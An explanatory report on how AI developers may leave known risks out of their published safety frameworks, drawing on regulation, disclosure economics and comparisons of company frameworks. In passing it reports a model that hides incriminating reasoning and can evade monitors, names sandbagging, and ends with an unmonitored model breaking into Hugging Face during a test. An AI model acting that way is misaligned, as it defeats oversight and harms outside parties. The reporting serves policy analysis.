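# Strategic omission in developer-authored AI risk registers

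## What a developer-written AI risk register is

An AI risk register is any document in which an AI developer lists the risks it says it will assess and manage. Developers publish these lists under many names, and regulators, courts and the public increasingly judge the companies by them. The developer usually writes the list, so it decides which risks to leave out. Strategic omission means leaving out a known or foreseeable risk because listing it would harm the developer's interests.

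The cybersecurity entry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks, is typical. It has a risk domain (a broad kind of risk, here cybersecurity), thresholds (levels of capability or harm at which the developer has to act), and a promised response. OpenAI set two thresholds for cybersecurity and named the upper one "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. OpenAI promises that at Critical it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls fit for a model that capable.

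### Where registers come from

Risk registers are much older than AI. In engineering or medicine, a register records the risks an organisation has found by following a fixed sequence of steps. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five AI companies' policies with the international standards that describe this sequence. Under the standards, an organisation sets criteria for judging which risks matter, identifies risks, works out how likely and how bad each one is, compares the results with its criteria, and treats the risks that need treatment. The standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general one, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the standard for medical devices combines the probability of harm with its severity. But they prescribe a way of searching for risks, and the register is supposed to list what that search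 finds.

Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers tend to name a preset group of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattack, without explaining how they looked for others. The aviation industry's risk threshold limits the probability of a specific harm, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An AI threshold usually describes a model capability instead, so the reader has to guess how likely harm becomes once a model has it. Some of this is unavoidable, because there are no accident records for capabilities that don't exist yet.

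The best-known AI risk registers are frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they test for and limit severe risks from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the AI evaluation group that first proposed such policies, dates the earliest to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy and xAI calls its own a Risk Management Framework, but the two documents serve roughly the same purpose.

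A system card, or model card, is a narrower document in which a developer reports the tests and known risks of one model. Developers also prepare compliance documents for the European Union, but the public may see only a summary of them. Publicly traded companies also list risks in their investor filings, mainly those that could hurt the business.

### Who requires a register

The first broad promises were voluntary, and no regulator can fine a company for breaking them. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that they promised to assess risks at every stage of a model's life and to set thresholds for the most severe ones. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.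 Each company would choose its own thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work towards shared ones, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The EU AI Act is binding. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for AI systems, from minimal to banned, and the Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. A provider is the developer that puts a model or system on the market. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks from such models. They can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which names four risks every signatory must assess. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that signatories must also supply a framework to the EU's AI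 Office. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first US state statute specifically on frontier AI safety. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, as defined in the statute. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, adds that the developer must update the framework every year and send its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. The developer must also report certain safety incidents. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to produce safety.

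### Why the author of the list also shapes the standard

Stelling and colleagues point out that SB 53's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply to breaches of a developer's own framework, although what counts as a breach remains legally unclear. This matters for omission because a company can break a promise to halt at some threshold, but it has promised nothing about a risk it never mentioned. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk limits such omissions somewhat, and a framework that ignored an obvious catastrophe might fail the duty to write a proper one. Beyond that minimum, a developer that promises more has more commitments it could be fined for breaking.

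There are decent reasons to let developers write the lists anyway. They see their models first, and the field moves faster than legislatures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, observe that voluntary measures may be easier to adapt, but they also cite a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. The California Legislature openly acknowledged how much it was leaving to the companies in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

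The developer that writes the standard often also applies it. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, the top leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026, OpenAI applied this process to the cybersecurity entry described above. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training and said that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) both confirmed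 that the model met the threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

The partial pause may well have kept OpenAI's promise, which was to stop only until it had specified safeguards for Critical models. But OpenAI decides when it has done so, and outsiders have no fixed standard to check the pause against. The entry did have some force, because OpenAI told the public that its model had crossed a threshold the company had set, and it delayed valuable work. Without the entry, nobody would have had a reason to ask whether OpenAI had halted.

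Outside rules can change which risks a developer lists. The Preparedness Framework tracks three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second register, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers four domains, including harmful manipulation, which means using models to distort people's behaviour, for instance in election interference. OpenAI probably listed manipulation because it is one of the four risks in the Code. The second register also has a lower threshold for harm. The first limits "severe harm" to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the second includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

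### How a developer makes a register, and where a risk can drop out

Developers start a risk register by gathering candidate risks. OpenAI says it draws on its own research, academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. Risks that nobody looks for are left out, and most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored had made almost no commitments to look for unknown risks.

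Next the developer applies inclusion criteria, the tests a risk must pass before it goes in the register. OpenAI uses five for the categories it tracks most closely:

- There must be an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm (plausible).
- OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm (measurable).
- The harm must meet OpenAI's definition of severe.
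- Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI (net new).
- The harm must be immediate once it happens, or impossible to remedy.

Each test is sensible on its own, but each can exclude a serious risk. A danger that nobody has learned to measure fails the second test. Harm that builds up slowly and can still be repaired fails the last. The "net new" test is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools or competitors' models already make possible, so the result depends on the baseline. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta uses similar criteria but does not require a risk to be measurable.

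OpenAI keeps some risks that don't meet its criteria for the first tier in a second tier of five "Research Categories", which it studies without the full set of duties. These include sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and nuclear and radiological threats.

The developer then sets thresholds, and at this stage a risk can remain in the register but lose its practical effect. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in its second register but sets capability tiers only for the other three domains. It explains that the approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That could be right, but a reader still can't tell what finding would oblige the company to hold a model back.

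Developers separately decide which models and activities their promises cover. OpenAI applies the processes in its second register to covered models it has deployed externally. It applies them to internal use only "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight. A register can therefore list a cyberattack risk and set a threshold for it without covering every setting where that risk could arise.

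A developer may remove further detail from the register when publishing it. The Frontier Governance Framework, for example, is the public summary of a safety document that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. Ziosi and colleagues note that some companies reserve the right to redact or summarise what they disclose, to protect intellectual property or security.

The developer then has to report, for each model, what its tests found and what went wrong. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the system card for Astra, includes an unfavourable result. The model was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. A developer that left out such a result would make its system card look better but leave the public less informed.

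Finally, developers revise their frameworks. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI split the "Model Autonomy" category into three. It gave AI self-improvement full tracking and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the research tier. Revisions can also add duties. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify new safety practices for training runs. OpenAI includes a change log. Stelling and colleagues warn that without one, and without reasons for the changes, outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment.

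### Strategic omission and other reasons for a gap

An omission is strategic only if the author knew of the risk, or could have foreseen it, and left it out to avoid the consequences of listing it, such as a delayed product, a lawsuit or bad press. The omission can happen at any step, so a threshold set too high to be reached in order to protect a launch date counts as much as a missing entry. An omission can be silence, as when a company publishes nothing about manipulation, or a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. For example, a company tells a half-truth if it reports that a model passed four cyber tests but doesn't mention that it failed a fifth.

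A company is not at fault for omitting a danger that no one could have anticipated. But the word "foreseeable" means that a company cannot plead ignorance if it skipped a test for fear of the result.

Withholding details that would help attackers is also legitimate, and usually easy to recognise. OpenAI reported that Astra had discovered and used two previously unknown software flaws during a test. The company said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers, and it did not publish instructions for exploiting them. The public learned that the risk was real and roughly how serious it was, which is all a register needs to convey. Security is a much weaker reason for leaving out the risk itself. OpenAI names even the risk from nuclear weapons, which it argues nobody can fully study outside a classified setting, and explains why its entry gives little detail.

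Strategic omission can be hard to distinguish from justified prioritising. A register that listed every conceivable harm would be useless, and OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size. When OpenAI decided to deal with persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed where the work would go instead, including its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. A company making an honest choice of priorities should do this, naming the excluded risk and saying what will happen to it. Such disclosure doesn't establish the motive, because a company can sincerely believe its reason for dropping a risk and also save money by dropping it, and the published text will be the same either way. Outsiders can at least check whether the company applied its criteria evenly, and whether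 it dropped the risk at about the time the risk became expensive to keep on the list.

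## Why a company may gain by leaving a risk out

An AI developer may gain by leaving a risk out of its register, even though readers know who wrote it and may suspect the worst if it contains nothing about, say, manipulation. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, this suspicion alone forces a seller to reveal everything, a result known as unravelling. AI developers meet few of those conditions, and each unmet condition can allow a company to benefit from an omission.

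### Why silence should not pay

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a monopolist who sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can say as much or as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because the buyer can count them later. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The buyer assumes the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, so the seller does best by disclosing the true number.

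The unravelling is easier to see with many people. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, Smith imagines students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. Others will then expect a silent student to have a 2.9, the average of the rest. A student with 3.5 loses by staying silent, so she reveals her grades, and so does everyone else above 2.9. The average of the silent students falls to 2.45, everyone above that reveals their grades, and this continues until only the students at the very bottom have no reason to do so.

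Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about his product to show, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". He meant the model to also cover a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator, which is roughly the position of an AI developer submitting its framework to the EU's AI Office.

The result holds only if the seller knows the facts and can reveal them at no cost, and the buyer can check them and knows that the seller has them. Milgrom pointed out that his version has a stronger condition. The buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no reader of a risk register can do.

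He also worked out that when the buyer can take in only a few of the facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows how many facts there are, so he isn't fooled, and he assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst he saw. By contrast, someone reading four test results in a system card usually doesn't know whether the company ran five tests or fifty.

### When disclosure costs something

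Verrecchia (1983) changed one assumption, making the firm pay a cost, c, to disclose. The firm now discloses only if its value, minus c, is at least what readers would assume from silence. Smith's slides give the condition for the cut-off T, below which firms stay silent:

T − c = the average value of all firms below T

If firm values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average value below the disclosure threshold T is T/2, so T = 2c, where c is the cost of disclosure. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the bottom fifth of firms silent, and a cost of 0.5 or more silences all of them. When the cost is 0.1, a firm worth 0.19 stays silent and is valued at 0.1, because paying to prove its true value would leave it with 0.09. Even readers who understand this can't tell a terrible silent firm from a slightly weak one.

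Smith mentions a common criticism of this model, that it assumes the cost is the same for every firm. That assumption surely fails for a risk register. A developer whose models are far from a dangerous capability loses little by listing that danger, while one whose next model may cross the threshold commits itself to expensive safeguards and perhaps a pause. Suppose the cost is 0.2 for the least safe developer and falls steadily to zero for the safest. The average cost is still 0.1, but the cut-off rises from 0.20 to about 0.29, so more developers with something worrying to report stay silent.

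Full disclosure can be one possible outcome in some models where the cost of disclosure varies unpredictably. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that whenever an outcome with partial silence also exists, full disclosure fails a stability test called neologism-proofness. Roughly, an outcome fails this test if some group of firms could upset it by making a new claim that only they would gain from making. So even where unravelling to full disclosure is possible in theory, it may be a poor prediction.

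### When readers doubt that the firm knows

Costs don't explain every case in which a company withholds information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, looked at news that would move a company's share price without affecting its future earnings, such as a forecast of annual profits. Managers are reluctant to release such news too. In Dye's model, they can get away with withholding it because investors can't be sure that managers have any news.

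The model fits AI testing quite well. Let v be the safety of an AI system, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The developer has learned v with probability q, and otherwise knows no more than the public. It can publish v truthfully or stay silent, but it can't prove that it doesn't know v. It wants the public's estimate of v to be as high as possible, so it stays silent whenever v is below some cut-off t.

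When the public sees silence, there are two explanations:

- The developer knows nothing. This has probability 1 − q, and the average safety in this case is 1/2.
- The developer knows v and is hiding it because it is below t. This has probability q·t, and the average safety is t/2.

The public's best estimate is the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. A developer exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by choosing either way, so t must equal that estimate:

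t = [(1 − q)/2 + q·t²/2] / [(1 − q) + q·t]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives (1 − q)·t + q·t² = (1 − q)/2 + q·t²/2. Collecting the terms on one side gives:

q·t²/2 + (1 − q)·t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

The positive solution simplifies to t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that the developer knows (q) | Cut-off for silence (t) | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
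| 0.5 | 0.414 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 90% |

At q = 0.5, an informed developer hides the worst 41% of possible results. When it does, the public values its model at 0.414, although the hidden results average only 0.207. Uninformed developers lose from this, because their models average 0.5 but the public also values them at 0.414.

When the public is 90% sure that the developer knows the result (q = 0.9), the cut-off drops to 0.240, so informed developers reveal much more. But most of the developers who still stay silent are now hiding a result. Even at 99%, informed developers hide the worst 9% of results.

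In a register, q is the reader's belief that the company has studied a risk and learned something about it. A developer can influence that belief through what it lists. If its framework promises to test every model for manipulation, readers will assume that it has the results, and leaving them out of a system card will look bad. If the framework never mentions manipulation, readers can't tell whether the developer tested for it. Omitting the risk from the framework therefore makes it less damaging to omit a bad result later. A rival can reduce this advantage by publishing its own results, since readers will then find it harder to believe that nobody else ran the test.

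Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model and showed how withholding can come to light. If investors learn bad news from another source, a manager may release information showing that things are less bad than they fear, which reveals that he had been withholding it. An AI company likewise reveals that it withheld test results if it answers an outside researcher's alarming finding with internal results from six months earlier.

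### Choosing not to know

In Dye's model chance decides whether the firm is informed. An AI developer largely decides this for itself, by testing or not testing.

Doubt alone gives a developer no reason to avoid testing. If a test is free and the developer can hide the result, testing always benefits the developer, because it can publish good news and withhold bad news. At q = 0.5, the public's estimate for a developer that stays silent is 0.414, which is what a developer that hasn't tested gets, while one that tests can expect about 0.586.

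A developer may prefer not to test for a risk when a bad result would have consequences even if unpublished. The result might oblige the company to pause or to report to a regulator, or a lawyer might find it in the company's files after an accident. In an invented example, a test costs $5 million and has a one-in-ten chance of triggering a delay that costs $200 million, so the expected cost of running it is $25 million. A developer that skips the test avoids that expected cost and can truthfully say it has no evidence of the risk.

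Greater openness about testing can make this worse. Suppose outsiders could verify whether a developer had run a test, but nobody required it to run one. A developer that had tested could no longer claim ignorance, so unravelling would force it to publish whatever it found, and on average its model would score 0.5. A developer that hadn't tested could prove that it didn't know the result, so the public would infer nothing from its silence and would also put its model at 0.5. Any cost of testing would then make not testing the better choice.

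There are two good objections to this argument. Developers often suspect what a test will show, and those who expect bad news have the most reason to skip it, so the public should rate an untested model below average. Testing also lets a developer fix a flaw before it causes an accident, a benefit not included in the calculation. These objections weaken the incentive to avoid testing, but some of it remains, particularly for harms that fall mostly on other people. A legal duty to test addresses the problem more directly, if it covers the risk in question.

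### Readers who trust silence too much

The argument so far assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from an omission. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from one to five and could show it to a receiver or show nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for higher guesses. With complete unravelling, a receiver who saw nothing would guess one.

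Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. The researchers also asked the players what they believed about each other. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld numbers. Their stated beliefs showed the same error as their guesses, so they seem to have misjudged the senders rather than suspected them correctly and failed to act on it.

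Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information when they got no repeated feedback. Readers of risk registers are mostly in the same position, because they rarely find out what a company left out, and may find out only years later. But the receivers in the experiment were guessing numbers in a simple game. A regulator with technical staff and the power to demand documents should do better than they did, though a journalist or a customer may not.

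Even a few trusting readers can give a developer reason to hide bad results. This example uses the same safety scale from 0 to 1 and assumes everyone knows that the developer has tested, which rules out Dye's kind of doubt. Half the public takes a silent developer's model to be average, at 0.5. The other half correctly infers that the developer stays silent only when the result is below a cut-off t, and so puts the model at t/2. If the developer cares about the average opinion, the cut-off solves t = 0.25 + t/4, which gives t = 1/3, so the developer hides the worst third of its results. If only a tenth of the public is trusting, it still hides the worst 9%.

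### What an entry costs and what an omission costs

The firms in these models have nothing more to do once they disclose a fact. An AI developer that lists a risk must also run tests and act on the results, and it can be fined under SB 53 if it doesn't do both. If it leaves the risk out, it may have no duties for that risk beyond the disputed minimum that the statute sets.

In an invented example, listing a risk costs a developer $20 million in tests and brings a 5% chance of a $1 million fine for breaching the entry, so the expected cost is $20.05 million. Omitting the risk leaves a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the company $500 million, so the expected cost is $10 million. A company that cares only about expected cost would leave the risk out unless the chance of an accident reached 4.01%, at which point the two expected costs would be equal.

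The fine adds only $50,000 to the cost of listing the risk. A larger fine would give developers more reason to omit the risk, because only those that list it can be fined. The table shows how the break-even point moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Omission is cheaper until the chance of the accident reaches |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 4% |
| The fine for breaching an entry is $100 million | 5% |
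| Listing and testing only halve the chance of the accident | 8% |
| Listing also brings a 10% chance of a delay costing $300 million | 10% |

Delay is probably the largest of these costs for a leading developer. OpenAI's cybersecurity entry led it to delay its largest planned training run in August 2026, and a $1 million fine is trivial by comparison. Unlike a penalty for breach, a penalty for omission would encourage a company to list the risk. If the company faced a 25% chance of paying $50 million for leaving the risk out, the expected cost of omission at the original 2% would be $22.5 million, more than the cost of listing it.

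The example counts only the company's own losses. If the accident caused $5 billion in damage and the company paid for a tenth of it, the expected damage from omission would be $100 million, five times the cost of listing the risk, but the company would still save about $10 million by omitting it.

It also counts the full cost of testing as a cost of listing the risk. A responsible developer might run the tests anyway, in which case publishing the entry would add only the $50,000 in expected fines and any delay it caused. So the incentive to omit the risk is strongest for a developer that wouldn't otherwise run the tests, or one that wants to be able to ignore the results.

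### What pushes companies towards listing

A company can benefit from a reputation for candour. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) models a firm whose managers apply Dye's cut-off only some of the time, while investors estimate how often they do so. If investors think the firm rarely hides bad news, they have less reason to lower their valuation of it when it discloses nothing. An AI developer could earn the same trust by publishing unflattering results, but that trust also makes it more profitable to hide one very bad result.

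Stelling and colleagues argue that public ratings can put pressure on developers, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They scored twelve frameworks, with results from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic and a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of its peers would have scored 54%. Such comparisons make it harder for a company to call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. But because scores are this low across the industry, a company can omit a lot without standing out.

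Some staff know what the company has tested and what it found, so they can judge an omission better than outside readers can. For them q is close to 1, and leaving a risk out of the published register won't mislead them. Engineers who care about safety may leave a company that ignores an obvious danger, or refuse to join it. Their influence depends on how easily the company can replace them and whether they feel free to talk.

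Investors want to know about a liability that could ruin the company, but they also profit from a quick launch and may prefer to keep the details from competitors and plaintiffs. Researchers can look in listed companies' annual reports for evidence of which interest has more influence on disclosure.

An insurer comes closer to Grossman's suspicious buyer because it can question the developer in writing before selling cover, charge more for vague answers, and in many cases refuse to pay if the developer concealed something important. Grossman also considered products whose quality is too costly to describe or check. The seller can offer a warranty that pays out if the product fails, and buyers will take anything less than full cover as a sign of low quality. An AI developer could promise to compensate its customers for specified failures. Such a promise would work for ordinary losses, but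 no company can credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

### How far the models fit AI companies

Disclosure costs and outsiders' doubt about whether a company has the information probably explain different omissions. Smith suggests that disclosure costs are the likelier explanation when managers plainly have the information, while doubt fits cases such as clinical trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders can't predict. The risk that AI might help someone build a biological weapon is widely known, so a developer that left it out of a framework would more likely be avoiding the duties that come with an entry than hiding the danger. Doubt better explains a missing test result, because outsiders may not know that the test took place.

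The models also predict that companies will disclose less than they actually do. Smith cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that models of voluntary disclosure can't account for how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may disclose bad news because they fear being sued for withholding it or want a reputation for being forthcoming, and the simplest models leave out both motives.

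No one at an AI company knows whether the chance of a given catastrophe is 2% or 5%, although the decision in the invented example depends entirely on which figure is right. A manager who wants to launch can sincerely settle on the lower one, and the company then omits the risk just as it would have after a cynical calculation.

The models also assume that bad news only hurts the firm. In AI, a dangerous capability can also be a selling point. When OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it admitted a hazard but also told customers and investors that the model was extremely good at finding software flaws. Developers may therefore be more willing to list cyberattack than the cost comparison suggests. They have no similar reason to list harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which few customers would take as evidence of a better product.

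## Which kinds of risk the frameworks leave out

Most published frameworks fit the prediction that developers more readily list dangers that also make their product look capable. Developers typically list weapons and cyberattacks, and leave out emotional dependence on a chatbot. The most detailed evidence comes from a study of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

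### What SaferAI measured and found

The researchers scored the twelve companies that had published a framework, as they promised at the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale runs from 0%, for a subject the company never mentions, to 100%. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

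The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The scores for identifying risks are the most relevant to omission.

| Company | Overall score | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
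| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 16% |

The overall score is a poor guide to what a company leaves out. Anthropic would still have come second if it had scored zero on identifying risks. Microsoft has the median overall score but ties for last on identifying risks.

Nine of the twelve companies cover two to four risk domains, drawn mostly from the same four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down an AI system. Only Google DeepMind covers all four. OpenAI leaves out manipulation but got the highest score for classifying known risks, 63% against Google DeepMind's 43%. The researchers gave OpenAI credit for dividing autonomy into several distinct risks.

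Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they excluded a domain. No company published probability or severity scores for the risks it identified, so readers can't see how each company ranked its risks.

Every company scored between 0% and 10% on processes for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest that their testers might come across something new, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a search designed to find such risks.

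That result slightly understates Meta's efforts. Stelling and colleagues separately scored the search for new risks after a model's release, and Meta and Cohere each got 50%, though most of the twelve again scored 10% or less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, compared five companies' 2025 frameworks. It reported that Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and designs new assessments if they find any. So at least one company has a rough process, although Meta doesn't say how often it holds the workshops.

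The researchers read only the frameworks, so they couldn't credit work that a company does but hasn't committed to. For example, Anthropic described open-ended adversarial testing in 2022, but they couldn't tell whether that was a lasting practice or a single experiment. They also scored whether a commitment exists, and a company can commit to a process that works badly. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

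Anthropic's scores are also out of date. They are based on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 the company replaced that version with what it calls a "comprehensive rewrite" (Anthropic, 2026), which adds regular reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models.

The sample also excludes the companies with the largest gaps. When Stelling and colleagues did their study, six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised at Seoul to publish a framework but hadn't done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

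### Seven risk domains in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. But OpenAI still used the April 2025 edition when it classified Astra in September.

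In the table below, "yes" means the company names the domain as one it manages, and "partly" means it covers only some of the domain or treats it as exploratory. The columns for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the 2025 editions that the Future of Life Institute compared, which the companies may have since revised. Anthropic's entries marked "2025" describe version 2.2.

| Risk domain | OpenAI Preparedness Framework (2025) | OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Anthropic (2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (2025) | xAI (2025) |
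|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Partly (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Partly | No (2025) | Yes | No | Partly |
| Discrimination | No | No | No (2025) | No | No | No |
| Mental health | No | No | No (2025) | No | No | No |
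| Concentration of power | No | No | No (2025) | No | No | No |

Half of the "partly" entries concern loss of control. OpenAI sets three tiers for it in the Frontier Governance Framework but calls them exploratory, except for AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind likewise treats misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as exploratory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment in more detail than any of these entries. One of its eight main claims is that the company's threat modelling for misalignment is sufficient. Applying that kind of argument to the whole list of domains would answer much of SaferAI's complaint.

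Companies disagree about whether to include manipulation. Anthropic consulted experts about highly persuasive models for version 2.2 of its framework and, according to the Future of Life Institute, judged the capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". Google DeepMind included manipulation in its own framework four months later, based on what it called early research. Anthropic may have been right that the research was limited, but Google DeepMind's entry makes it harder to argue that the research was too limited for any entry.

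No company in the table has an entry for discrimination, mental health or concentration of power. These risks share little except that they are hard to describe as a single catastrophic event. Discrimination and damage to mental health affect people one at a time, through ordinary use of the product. Concentration of power means that a few people or organisations use AI to gain control that nobody else can check. The developer has an unusual conflict of interest over this risk, because its own leaders could cause it.

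OpenAI discusses concentration of power elsewhere, in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed in November 2026. The essay argues that competition between companies helps prevent such concentration. That may be true, but a register entry would commit OpenAI to looking for signs of the problem, which the essay does not do.

### Which risks the inclusion criteria exclude

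OpenAI and Meta publish the tests they use to decide which risks to include. OpenAI requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate or irremediable. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that a capability must meet all five criteria. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and irreparable. But Stelling and colleagues report that neither company explains which test each excluded risk failed.

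Requiring a risk to pass every test excludes more risks than any single test would. If a serious risk had a hypothetical 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all five of OpenAI's tests only 33% of the time and all four of Meta's 41% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller because the tests overlap. For example, a risk with a well-understood cause is usually easier to measure.

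The plausibility test mainly affects risks from autonomous AI, because nobody has fully traced how these risks would lead to mass harm. OpenAI keeps self-replication and long-range autonomy in its research tier, presumably for this reason. Readers can't easily check judgements about plausibility. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways.

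Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, excludes autonomy and self-replication from its framework, along with radiological and nuclear risks. It argues that studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", and often lack a clear threat model. Most companies gave no reason for their exclusions. Cohere gave one but still scored no more than 10% for explaining its exclusions. Its reasoning is also weak, because poor studies leave the size of a risk unknown and so can't justify treating it as small.

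A later incident has also weakened the argument. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. Cohere could reply that its own models are less capable, and the incident fell far short of self-replication. Even so, the incident makes it much harder to call autonomous misbehaviour a purely theoretical concern.

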